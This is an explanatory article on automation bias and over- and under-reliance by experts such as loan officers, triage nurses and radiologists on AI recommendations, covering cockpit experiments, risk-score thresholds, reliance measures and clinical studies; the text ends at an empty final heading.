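# Automation bias and over-reliance on AI recommendations in expert decisions such as lending and medical triage

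## What is automation bias, and how do experts receive AI advice?

Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves relative to other available evidence. Psychologists introduced the term in the 1990s in research on flying, and researchers now apply it to anyone who sees a computer's recommendation when making a decision, including loan officers and emergency nurses. Both groups use software that estimates how a case will turn out, but they usually make the final decision themselves. They can err by relying on the software too much or too little.

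Suppose a bank's model estimates a 74% chance that a loan applicant will repay, and the loan officer's screen shows a recommendation to approve. The file also contains a letter, which the model didn't use, saying that the applicant's employer will close its local plant next month. If the officer approves the loan and the borrower stops paying, she has accepted wrong advice. Now suppose there is no letter and the applicant would have repaid, but the officer turns him down because she dislikes his uneven, self-employed income. She has rejected correct advice, and nobody will find out because he never received a loan to repay.

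A 58-year-old woman arrives at the emergency department with nausea and an aching jaw. Triage software suggests level 4 on a five-level scale, where level 1 is the most urgent. The nurse can see that she is grey and sweating, which points to a heart attack, but the software has no field for these signs. If he enters level 4 anyway, she waits when she should not. An hour later, the software suggests level 2 for a feverish man whose pulse and blood pressure together fit a dangerous infection. The nurse thinks it is flu and enters level 4, and the infection spreads.

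### Two errors and their causes

Over-reliance means accepting AI advice that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting AI advice that is right. An override is a final decision that differs from the AI's recommendation. It can prevent an error or introduce one, depending on whether the recommendation was wrong or right.

Over-reliance can lead to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, the expert acts on wrong advice despite contrary information, as when a radiologist orders a biopsy of a harmless spot because software marked it. In an error of omission, the expert misses a problem because the system did not flag it, as when a radiologist takes an unmarked scan to be clean and passes over a tumour.

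Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. Suppose a model is right in 90 cases out of 100 and the expert knows nothing that the model lacks. If she follows it every time, she will accept ten wrong recommendations, but she has no better policy. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) therefore makes contrary evidence part of the concept. A pilot who obeys a navigation instruction may be biased if the flight instruments visibly disagree, but not if nothing contradicts the instruction.

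They also distinguish a weak form of the bias, in which people follow the system without looking at contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they look at the evidence and still defer to the system. The nurse who never looks up from the screen shows the weak form, while the nurse who notices the grey skin but decides the computer must be right shows the strong form. Two rival explanations lie behind the distinction. One is that people use the machine's answer as a mental shortcut to avoid the effort of checking, and the other is that they place too much trust in what the machine can do. A prompt to look at the patient might help the first nurse but would do little for the second, who has already looked.

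Under-reliance has its own causes. Algorithm aversion is a preference for human judgement over an algorithm, even one known to be more accurate. Jovchevski and colleagues trace the label to 2015 work by Berkeley Dietvorst and others on people who discount or avoid algorithmic advice after seeing it err. In automation neglect, the expert considers the AI's evidence but gives it less weight than it deserves. The loan officer who overrides the model because of the letter about the plant closure is instead using private information, which is whatever the expert knows about a case and the AI does not. This knowledge is one of the main reasons for involving her in the decision.

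### What the cockpit experiments found

The most often cited figure on automation bias comes from an experiment in a NASA flight simulator. As the experiment is usually described, including by Jovchevski and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. About 75% of pilots complied, while only 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist.

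The story comes from a small experiment described in *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991). Twelve airline crews flew a short-haul trip with one of three checklists: a paper one, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge every item, and a more automated electronic one that sensed which items were complete and marked them off automatically. On the last leg, an engine-fire warning lit up for nine seconds just after takeoff. Both engines then lost power, the right one far more than the left, so shutting down the left engine was the mistake.

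Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, examined what the crews decided. The famous percentages, 75% with the self-sensing checklist and 25% with paper, are shares of crews, not individual pilots, and Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reported them that way. Four crews used each checklist, so 75% means three crews and 25% means one. Across both electronic versions, five of the eight crews shut down the left engine. With samples this small, chance could plausibly produce the 75%-to-25% difference. If the checklist had made no difference and four of the eight crews in that comparison were going to err anyway, three or more of those four would have been in the self-sensing group about a quarter of the time.

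Mosier and colleagues also compared crews who worked from the checklist with crews who worked from memory, and concluded that both habit and automation make people less likely to gather information before they act. The engine-fire figure is best read as the observation that started a research programme.

Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on five studies, provides firmer evidence. In the first study, 80 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago did a simplified flying task. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point. There were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the gauges and map were always accurate but the aid was not always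 accurate. By design, the aid did not announce six events and gave a wrong instruction on six others.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, while students without it missed 0.18. Students also followed an average of 3.92 of the aid's six wrong instructions, even though they could see a gauge or map that they knew to be right. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

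The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can therefore raise average accuracy while creating new errors. But the aid itself was right on 88 events, so students who had it did about as well as if they had always followed it, even though they also had perfectly accurate instruments.

Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map tended to make more errors of both omission and commission. Overestimating the aid's accuracy does not explain the errors, since students guessed that it caught about 81% of events when it caught 94%. In a second experiment, Skitka tested three remedies on 144 students. Neither adding a second crew member nor displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction affected either type of error. Teaching students about automation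 bias beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions they followed from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but not the number of unflagged events they missed.

Professional experience may not protect people from automation bias. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put working pilots of computerised airliners, rather than students, through similar tests. They defined the bias as the errors people make when they use automated cues instead of searching and thinking vigilantly. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, the more experienced pilots in that study were more prone to errors of omission.

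Researchers at first attributed much of automation bias to divided attention, which is common in a cockpit. A 2017 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Jovchevski and colleagues discuss, also found the bias in single tasks, such as reading an electrocardiogram or looking for cancer on a scan. An earlier review, by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey in 2010, reported that the bias tends to grow when an aid recommends a specific action and to shrink when it only supports the person's own analysis. The bias therefore depends partly on what the expert sees on the screen, which starts as a number.

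### From past cases to a score

A risk score is a number, often a probability, that a model gives for an outcome such as loan repayment or admission to intensive care. Developers build the model from past cases with known outcomes. In lending, these are many old applications, with details such as income and existing debts, and a record of whether each borrower paid. A fitting procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as possible, and the developers then test it on cases they held back. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, trained such a model on repayment data from the consumer lender Home Credit to study how loan specialists use its scores.

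A repayment score of 74% describes a group more than a person, since any one applicant either repays or does not. The score is calibrated if about 74% of all applicants who get about that score repay. Lenders can check this simply by sorting past cases into bands by score and comparing each band's scores with its actual repayment rate. If only 60% of the "74%" group repaid, an officer who took the score at face value would lend too freely, through no bias of her own.

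A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless. If 90% of a bank's borrowers repay, a model that gives every applicant a 90% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot distinguish one applicant from another. Calibration can also worsen when conditions change. A model fitted in good years will overstate repayment in a recession, and a model fitted at one hospital may be poorly calibrated at another. Lenders also observe repayment only on the loans they made, so they know least about the applicants they rejected.

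### How a threshold turns a score into advice

A score is not yet a recommendation. To get one, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score at which the advice switches from one answer to the other, and the right place for it depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability of repayment, G the lender's gain if the borrower repays and L its loss if the borrower does not. Lending pays on average when

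p × G > (1 − p) × L, which is the same as p > L / (G + L).

A bank that earns $1,000 on a good loan and loses $4,000 on a bad one should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 80%. If denying a good loan costs as much as approving a bad one, the threshold falls to 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong made the two mistakes equally costly by paying participants ten cents for every correct decision, whether an approval or a denial. Some participants saw the score itself, while others saw only whether it was above or below a threshold that the experimenters set at 30%, 50% or 70%. Showing a score only as one of a few categories is called coarsening. It loses information because, with a threshold of 50%, participants see the same message for an applicant at 51% as for one at 99%.

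In triage, the opposite error is worse. If leaving a critically ill patient in the waiting room is 19 times as bad as rushing a stable one to a bed, then by the same reasoning the software should recommend urgent care whenever the risk of critical illness exceeds 1 in 20. Of the patients just above that threshold, about 19 in 20 will turn out to be stable. The recommendation was still sound for all of them, but a nurse who has seen a run of these false alarms may well stop trusting them.

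"Wrong advice" can mean either advice that the outcome later contradicted or advice that was poor given what anyone could have known at the time. Even a perfectly calibrated model gives plenty of advice that is wrong in the first sense. Whoever set the threshold for a recommendation also judged in advance how serious each kind of error would be, and an expert who sees only the recommendation cannot tell whether she would have judged the same way.

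### Where the human sits

American mortgage lending has used this arrangement for decades. A lender enters the application into an automated underwriting system, usually one run by Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, the two government-sponsored companies that buy mortgages from lenders. The system returns a category, such as Fannie Mae's "Approve/Eligible" or "Refer with Caution". This category indicates whether the loan meets the buyer's standards, but the lender still decides whether to make the loan. Staff must verify the income and other facts in an application even if the system approves it. If the system refers the application, an underwriter may review the file by hand or the lender may decline it.

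Triage software also turns scores into a category, which it recommends to a nurse. Levin, Steinhart and colleagues (2026) describe a system used at three American emergency departments in *AI-Based Triage Decision Support*. It uses information that staff already record on arrival: the patient's age, sex, mode of arrival, vital signs, main complaint and current medical problems. From these it estimates the probabilities of critical care (death in hospital or admission to intensive care), emergency surgery and hospital admission. If either of the first two probabilities crosses a set threshold, the software recommends level 1 or 2. Otherwise it uses the probability of admission to choose between levels 3, 4 and 5.

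The recommended level appears on the nurse's screen within seconds, with plain-language reasons specific to that patient. The nurse may enter the same level or a different one. A difference of one level can change the visit considerably. Staff see high-urgency patients at once and often send low-urgency patients to a fast-track area for quick treatment, while patients in the middle, at level 3, typically wait longer, according to Levin and colleagues.

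## How can one tell that an expert relies on AI too much or too little?

Suppose a triage nurse entered the software's recommended triage level for 90% of her patients. That percentage is her adherence, which measures how often her decisions match the advice, whether the advice is right or wrong. It does not show whether she relies on the software too much, because she may have copied the recommendations without assessing the patients, or she may have examined every patient and usually reached the same answer as the software.

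To tell whether an expert relies on AI too much or too little, one needs three facts about each case: what the expert would have decided alone, what the AI recommended, and which answer was right. Asking experts how much they trust the AI is no substitute, because a nurse may distrust the software and still follow it when the waiting room is full. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, treat over-reliance as a behavior rather than a feeling.

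### Why agreement proves little

Two competent decision-makers will often agree without influencing each other. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which 12 Italian radiologists judged 120 knee MRI scans before and after seeing a diagnosis from a simulated AI. The AI was right 80% of the time, and the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own. If the diagnoses were yes-or-no answers and the two made their errors independently, both would be right on about 63% of scans and both wrong on about 4%, so they would agree on about 67% without any advice. After seeing the advice, the radiologists agreed with the AI on 71%.

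In another experiment from the same analysis, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures on X-rays. Their final answers agreed with the AI's 72% of the time, a rate similar to the radiologists'. But the orthopaedists switched to the AI's answer after 19% of its recommendations, and the radiologists after only 3%. Campagner and colleagues also calculated an influence index, which is agreement after the advice minus agreement before it, adjusted for chance. It was 0.27 for the X-rays and about zero for the MRI scans. These differences can be measured only if doctors record their judgements before seeing the advice.

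Most experimenters now ask participants for a judgement, show them the AI's advice and then ask again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) found this procedure in 20 of the 22 studies it reviewed. One drawback is that people who have just committed to an answer may defend it, whereas in ordinary work the advice is often on the screen from the start. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, so researchers have tried these measures far more on lay people than on nurses or loan officers.

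Records from ordinary work seldom include the expert's judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026), a study of AI used in clinical practice to find blood clots in the lungs, reports that radiologists' disagreement with the AI fell sharply at first and then levelled off. According to the study, this pattern could mean either that the radiologists had learned when the AI was reliable or that they had stopped checking it.

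### What the measures count

The rate of over-reliance is the share of wrong recommendations that the expert accepts, and the rate of under-reliance is the share of right recommendations that they reject. Some researchers divide by all cases instead, which makes the figures much smaller. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 Hungarian high-school students to look for arthritis on knee X-rays with help from an AI. By the original labels, the students accepted wrong advice in 15.6% of all cases. The AI was wrong in 30% of cases, so the students accepted about half of the wrong advice they received.

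Both rates can include errors that the advice did not cause. If the software wrongly suggests level 4 and a nurse would have chosen level 4 anyway, she counts as over-reliant even if she never looked at the screen. Three other measures avoid this problem by using the judgement the expert made before seeing the advice.

The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements with the AI in which the expert then changes to the AI's answer. A loan officer who initially disagrees with the model on 40 applications and switches to its answer on 10 has a switch fraction of 25%. The figure doesn't show whether those 10 changes improved the decisions.

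Weight of advice does a similar job for numerical estimates:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the officer first puts an applicant's chance of repaying at 60%, sees a model score of 80% and settles on 65%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the score, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the score, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted it. The weight is undefined if her first estimate equals the score. The right weight depends on what the officer knows. She should move far towards an accurate model's score when she knows little about the applicant, and less far when she has information the model lacks.

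The most direct measure of harm is the share of correct first judgements that wrong advice overturns. Suppose a nurse's first judgement was right and the software was wrong for 20 patients. If she switched to the wrong triage level for five of them, the share is 25%. Researchers often report the remaining 75%, which they call relative self-reliance. They pair it with relative AI reliance, the share of wrong first judgements that the expert corrects after receiving correct advice.

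These shares can be based on very few cases. If an expert and an AI were as accurate as those in the MRI experiment and made errors independently, the expert's first judgement would be right and the AI's advice wrong on only about 16 scans in 100. A precise figure for one radiologist therefore requires several hundred scans.

### Adherence and discernment

An expert can accept much more wrong advice from an AI than a colleague does and still make better decisions. Suppose two experts judge the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI is right in 80 of them.

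| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations followed (out of 80) | 76 | 60 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (out of 20) | 14 | 4 |
| Adherence | 90% | 64% |
| Rate of over-reliance | 70% | 20% |
| Rate of under-reliance | 5% | 25% |
| Correct decisions | 82% | 76% |

In a yes-or-no case, rejecting a wrong recommendation yields the right answer, so A gets 76 + 6 = 82 cases right and B gets 60 + 16 = 76. The AI alone would have got 80 right, so A improves on it and B does worse. Overriding wrong advice adds a correct decision and overriding right advice removes one, so A gains 6 and loses 4, while B gains 16 and loses 20. A reviewer who looked only at over-reliance would still send A for retraining.

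Discernment is the ability to accept right advice and reject wrong advice, and by a simple measure B has more of it than A. She follows 75% of right recommendations and 20% of wrong ones, a gap of 55 percentage points, while A's gap is 25 points. But B overrides too often for an AI that is right four times out of five. Overriding makes sense only when the AI is more likely to be wrong than right in that case, and B was right in just 16 of her 36 overrides.

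This comparison counts all errors as equally serious. If most of A's errors were missed heart attacks and most of B's were false alarms, B might be the safer nurse despite her lower score.

Counting errors by type can also point to the wrong remedy. Suppose another expert follows 74 right recommendations and 16 wrong ones, and so gets 78 of 100 cases right. Sixteen of her 22 errors come from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that she relies on the AI too much. Yet she would have got 80 cases right if she had always followed it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that such contradictions arise from the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers find that a person with an AI does worse than the AI alone, which implies under-reliance, but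 also that most of the person's errors are cases of over-reliance.

Guo and colleagues measure reliance only where the expert's own judgement differs from the AI's, because when the two agree the expert has nothing to choose between. They then compare the expert with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each judgement is to be right, given everything visible in the case. This ideal decision-maker's accuracy is called the Bayesian benchmark.

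Suppose a radiologist disagrees with the AI on 100 scans. Sixty of the scans are sharp, and the AI is right on 48 of them. The other 40 are blurred, and the AI is right on only 8. Always following the AI would give 56 correct answers, and always ignoring it would give 44. The best policy is to follow it on sharp scans and ignore it on blurred ones, which gives 48 + 32 = 80.

The radiologist follows the AI on 80 scans, 55 sharp and 25 blurred, and gets 62 right. Anyone who followed it 80 times could have got at most 68 right, by following it on all 60 sharp scans and only 20 blurred ones. She therefore falls 18 correct answers short of the benchmark, 12 because she follows the AI too often and 6 because she follows it on the wrong scans. Guo and colleagues call the first part reliance loss and the second discrimination loss. The two may need different remedies. Figures on the AI's past accuracy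 could help someone who misjudges how good it is overall, while someone who picks the wrong cases may need a better display or more reason to look closely.

### How much weight did the AI's evidence get?

Counts of decisions do not show how much weight an expert gave the AI's evidence, or how much it deserved. Economists often estimate this with a model named after David Grether. It expresses each piece of evidence as a likelihood ratio. In lending, this is how many times more common the evidence is among borrowers who repay than among those who default. A ratio of 4 favours repayment, and a ratio of 1/4 counts against it to the same degree. If the officer's evidence and the AI's are independent, then

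posterior odds = prior odds × own likelihood ratio × (AI likelihood ratio)^α

The prior odds describe borrowers in general, and the posterior odds describe this applicant once the officer has considered both sources. When α = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule, the correct way to combine independent evidence. An α above 1 is automation bias, and an α below 1 is automation neglect. When α = 0, the officer ignores the AI.

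Suppose two applicants come from a group in which two borrowers repay for every one who defaults, so the prior odds of repayment are 2 to 1. The officer approves any loan that is more likely than not to be repaid.

The first applicant impresses the officer, whose own evidence has a ratio of 3, but the AI's evidence has a ratio of 1/4. If she weighs both correctly, the odds of repayment are 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5, or a 60% chance, and she should approve the loan. With α = 2, the AI's ratio becomes 1/16, the chance falls to 27%, and she wrongly denies the loan.

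The second applicant looks weak to the officer, with a ratio of 1/3, while the AI's ratio is 4. The correct odds are 2 × 1/3 × 4, or about 2.7, a 73% chance. With α = 0.25, the AI's ratio shrinks from 4 to about 1.4 and the chance drops to 49%, so she again denies a good loan.

When the officer and the AI both favour an applicant from this group, the officer approves at any α of 0 or more. A researcher trying to detect bias from approvals and denials alone therefore learns most from cases where the evidence conflicts.

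*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, 2026) tested a version of the model on 377 Americans recruited online. For each of 160 photographs of faces, participants estimated the probability that the person was over 21, then read an AI's verdict ("More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21") and could revise their estimate. The AI was right 76% of the time. Participants' first estimates were on the correct side of 50% in 62% of cases, and their final estimates in 66%.

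This version raises the AI's evidence to one power and the person's own first estimate to another. The best-fitting powers were 0.51 for the AI and 0.78 for the first estimate. Kovach and colleagues define automation neglect as giving the AI less weight than one's own view, so these averages indicate neglect.

Participants under-reacted to the AI when they were unsure and over-reacted when they were nearly certain, a difference that the averages conceal. When they gave a 40–50% chance that someone was over 21 and the AI answered "Over 21", they raised their estimates by about 8 points, whereas Bayes' rule with independent evidence calls for about 24. When they started at 10% or below, the same answer raised their average estimate from 2.5% to 32%, although Bayes' rule would have raised it to 7% at most. These large increases may still have been sensible if people who said 2.5% were much less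 reliable than that number implies.

Two other models predicted the pooled answers better. In the simpler one, people keep their estimate if it is on the AI's side of 50%, and otherwise move part of the way to 50%. In the other, they move a fixed fraction of the way towards a typical value, such as 85% after "Over 21". A single α conveniently summarizes how people weigh advice, but it may be a poor description of how they arrive at a particular answer.

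### When the expert and the AI use the same evidence

Multiplying the expert's likelihood ratio by the AI's is correct only if each adds new information. A loan officer and a model often react to the same facts, such as income and existing debts. Suppose the prior odds of repayment are 2, the officer's ratio is 3, the AI's is 4, and everything she noticed is already in the AI's score. The correct odds are 2 × 4 = 8, or an 89% chance of repayment. If she multiplies all three numbers, she gets 24, or 96%, because she has counted the same facts twice.

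The overlap can also mislead the researcher. Suppose the officer recognises it and correctly settles on odds of 8. A researcher who assumes independence will solve 2 × 3 × 4^α = 8, get an α of about 0.21, and diagnose severe automation neglect. If the officer's own ratio had been 1/3 instead of 3, the correct odds would still be 8, but the researcher would get an α of about 1.8 and diagnose automation bias, even though the officer made no mistake in either case.

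In the lending experiment by Dreyfuss and Hoong, the specialists' own reading of an application did not help to predict repayment once the AI's score was known, so the overlap with the AI's information was complete. The overlap is usually partial. Calculating the correct estimate then requires knowing how often the AI gives each answer among cases that look the same to the expert, which few experts or researchers know. Kovach and colleagues told half of their participants how often the AI was right about people over and under 21, but even these participants could not have worked out the correct estimate without assuming that the AI's answers were independent of their own information. Experts may make this assumption too. In an experiment in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023), radiologists treated the AI's predictions as independent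 of their own information.

### When the right answer is disputed or missing

Every measure that separates right advice from wrong needs a reference answer, which researchers call the ground truth. In medicine this is often another doctor's opinion. Baltay and colleagues scored their students' decisions against the labels in a public collection of X-rays, and again against the judgments of one radiologist and two radiology residents. The panel found 23 of the 50 images too ambiguous to label. On the other 27, the same student decisions counted as over-reliance in 11.4% of cases by the public labels and 7.8% by the panel's.

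The whole difference came from five images that were healthy according to the public labels but arthritic according to the panel. The AI classified three of the five as arthritic. Students agreed with it on those three in 101 instances, which count as over-reliance under the public labels but as acceptance of correct advice under the panel's. On the other two, 51 instances of agreement changed from correct to over-reliance under the panel's labels. The panel's labels were not clearly more accurate, since its members' independent grades on a five-point scale agreed only slightly more than chance would predict. Because the experiment tested teenagers, it is weak evidence of how often doctors over-rely on AI, but the scoring problem would be the same with doctors.

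An AI trained on disputed labels may learn the labellers' habits, and people who follow it will then appear to improve when researchers score them against the same labels. In Baltay and colleagues' experiment, the AI's apparent benefit was concentrated in the 23 images that the panel could not decide on.

In triage, the decision can change the outcome that researchers later treat as the correct answer. If the software correctly flags a dangerous infection and the nurse rushes the patient to treatment, the patient may never need intensive care. A researcher who counts intensive-care admissions will then record the warning as a false alarm.

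Lenders face the selective labels problem, in which the decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. If an officer follows a wrong recommendation to approve a loan, the default eventually appears in the bank's records, but the records don't show whether an applicant she rejected on the AI's recommendation would have repaid.

Suppose the AI recommends denying 200 loan applications. The officers approve 40 of them anyway, and 34 of those borrowers repay. The officers presumably chose the 40 that looked best to them, so the 85% repayment rate in that group doesn't show what share of all 200 denials were wrong. Of the 160 applicants they turned down, anywhere from none to all might have repaid, so between 17% and 97% of the AI's denials could have been wrong. The officers' rate of over-reliance, meaning the share of those wrong denials they followed, could be anywhere from zero to 82%.

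Experimenters can avoid some of this by using old loans with known outcomes, as Dreyfuss and Hoong did, but these tests leave out the applicants the lender rejected. A bank could learn more by approving a small random sample of the applications it would normally deny, if it were willing to accept the losses. It could also assign applications to officers at random and see how the extra loans made by the more lenient officers turn out, though this would reveal nothing about applicants whom every officer rejects.

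## How often do clinicians follow AI advice that is wrong?

Published figures range from about 4% to about 50%, partly because the low ones are percentages of all decisions clinicians made with an AI, while the high ones are percentages of only the cases where the AI was wrong. Nearly all come from experiments on test cases, in which the AI's error rate was often far higher than a hospital would tolerate.

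### Mammograms with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on the standard BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from a simulated system that they believed was a real AI. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

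| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group, who had worked for more than 15 years on average according to Inside Precision Medicine, still got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. All three groups also gave wrong ratings after nearly a fifth of the correct suggestions (first column), so they must have rejected that advice.

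Inexperienced radiologists were especially prone to follow AI suggestions that were too high, an error that can lead to a needless biopsy in a screening clinic. They averaged 4.0 on the study's measure of this bias, compared with 2.4 for moderately experienced radiologists and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) accepts that the experiment shows that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not that it measures the effect in routine screening. The AI was simulated, it erred on 30% of the test cases, and the ratings had no consequences for patients. The error rate is the weakest of these objections. Frequent AI errors give radiologists more chances to make mistakes, but they don't obviously make a radiologist more likely to accept any given error. A radiologist who has seen an AI err several times in an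 hour has more reason to check its advice than one who sees it err once a month.

The lack of a baseline is a bigger problem. Diagnostic Imaging reported that Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged they had not tested the radiologists without AI. Many of the radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 scans anyway.

### When the AI misses a cancer

A newer experiment, reported in *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), used a commercial product from Lunit and did include a baseline. Ten readers from the British breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience, interpreted 60 mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, the same 60 with it. The researchers chose many mammograms that the product had misread. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and had marked something suspicious on 14 of the 20 healthy scans.

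Readers made errors of omission on the 14 cancers the AI missed. Their median sensitivity (the share of these cancers they caught) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it.

The false alarms had the opposite effect. Working alone, the readers correctly cleared 21% of the 14 healthy scans that the AI had marked, but with the AI they cleared 39%. One possible reason is that low scores reassured them, since the product marked any area that it scored at 10 or more out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reproduces a healthy scan with three marks, two scored at 35 and one at 10. Six of the 10 readers found something suspicious on it unaided, but only two did with the AI.

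Both results would also follow if the readers had become less willing to recall women for further tests. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the effect of the AI can't be separated from any other change between the rounds. The eye-tracking data count somewhat against this explanation. On the missed cancers, readers' eyes came to rest slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that correct suggestions did not change how readers looked at the scans. The differences are small, though, and come from 10 people.

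Looking where the AI points can also be useful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. The experiment involved 12 radiologists and 150 women, half of whom had cancer, according to the radiological society RSNA. Narrowing the search helps when the AI has marked the right place. If the AI misses a cancer and marks nothing, the radiologist has to search the whole image to find it, even though the AI seemed to make that search unnecessary.

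### When wrong advice overturns a correct judgement

Pathologists often have to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample, because a genetic test can miss a mutation if the sample contains too few of them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to make this estimate for 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's prediction on the screen. The predictions came from a working model that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

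Without time pressure, the AI's advice reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 percentage points to 11.7. Rosbach and colleagues also counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA sequencing. Experts switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 estimates. Of these switches, 29 corrected an error and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

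The two results are compatible. An expert who lowers an estimate from 80% to 60% when the truth is 50% becomes much more accurate, but both estimates are on the correct side of the 25% cutoff. An expert who moves from 27% to 23% has barely changed the estimate, but the laboratory may now reject a usable sample.

The paper's headline automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 harmful switches as a share of all 560 estimates. Many of those estimates came with good advice or started out wrong, so the rate is a poor measure of how often wrong advice changed a correct estimate. Some of the switches may also be ordinary inconsistency. A person who estimates the same image twice, two weeks apart, can give answers on different sides of 25% without any advice, and nobody in the experiment did the task twice without AI. Rosbach and colleagues note that a 2012 review of other medical tasks, by Kate Goddard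 and others, found rates of 6% to 11% on the same measure.

A study of fatty deposits in the neck arteries found a similar number. In *Large language model assistance for report-based carotid plaque AHA classification*, junior physicians sorted the deposits into types with help from the language model DeepSeek-R1. Of their 800 readings, 33 (4.1%) were right without the AI and wrong with it. Over the same readings, their most common mistake, putting the most advanced type one category too low, fell from 88 cases to 21, so the 33 new errors alone would give a misleading picture of the model's effect.

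### Advice on diagnosis and treatment

The rates are much higher when researchers calculate them only from cases where the advice was wrong. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) recruited 59 nurses and 9 physicians through an online panel for *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases, each with a diagnosis and recommendation from a language model, and accepted or rejected the advice. Ten recommendations were right and 11 were deliberately wrong.

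The participants accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 right ones (16%). Half the participants had only 45 seconds per case, and the researchers counted the 50 decisions that ran out of time as rejections. Without those 50, participants accepted 52% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 13% of the right ones.

After each case, participants learned whether the AI had been right. The first wrong recommendation came after four correct ones, and 28 of the 68 participants (41%) accepted it. Participants accepted 51% of the later wrong recommendations, even though they had by then seen the AI fail repeatedly. The later cases may have been harder to judge, but these results show no sign that feedback alone taught people to resist bad advice.

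The 50% figure has several weaknesses as an estimate for practice. Participants never gave their own diagnosis, so the advice may not have caused all of these errors. Diagnosis is also not the main work of most nurses, and the researchers did not check anyone's licence. Specialists may behave differently. Choudhury and colleagues contrast their result with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI overall.

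*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that tested whether doctors with some AI training would follow its incorrect advice. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, who had all completed a 20-hour course on using language models and evaluating their output, had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions. Half received unaltered suggestions, and the other half received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

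Blinded reviewers scored the reasoning of physicians offered unaltered AI advice at 84.9% on average, and that of physicians offered some flawed advice at 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. These averages cover all six cases, but only three of the second group's cases came with flawed advice. If the sound advice did no harm, the loss on those three must have been about twice as large as the average loss. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants chose to consult the AI, so those who read the flawed advice may have done even worse.

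Sánchez observes that the trial had no untrained group for comparison and that untrained doctors might have done worse, so the results do not show that the training was useless. The trial also had no group without AI, so it remains unknown whether advice that is wrong half the time is worse than no advice.

Trust in machines may not explain results like these. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice from what they believed was either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell about equally in both cases. Much of what researchers record as automation bias may be the ordinary difficulty people have rejecting advice that sounds competent.

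### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

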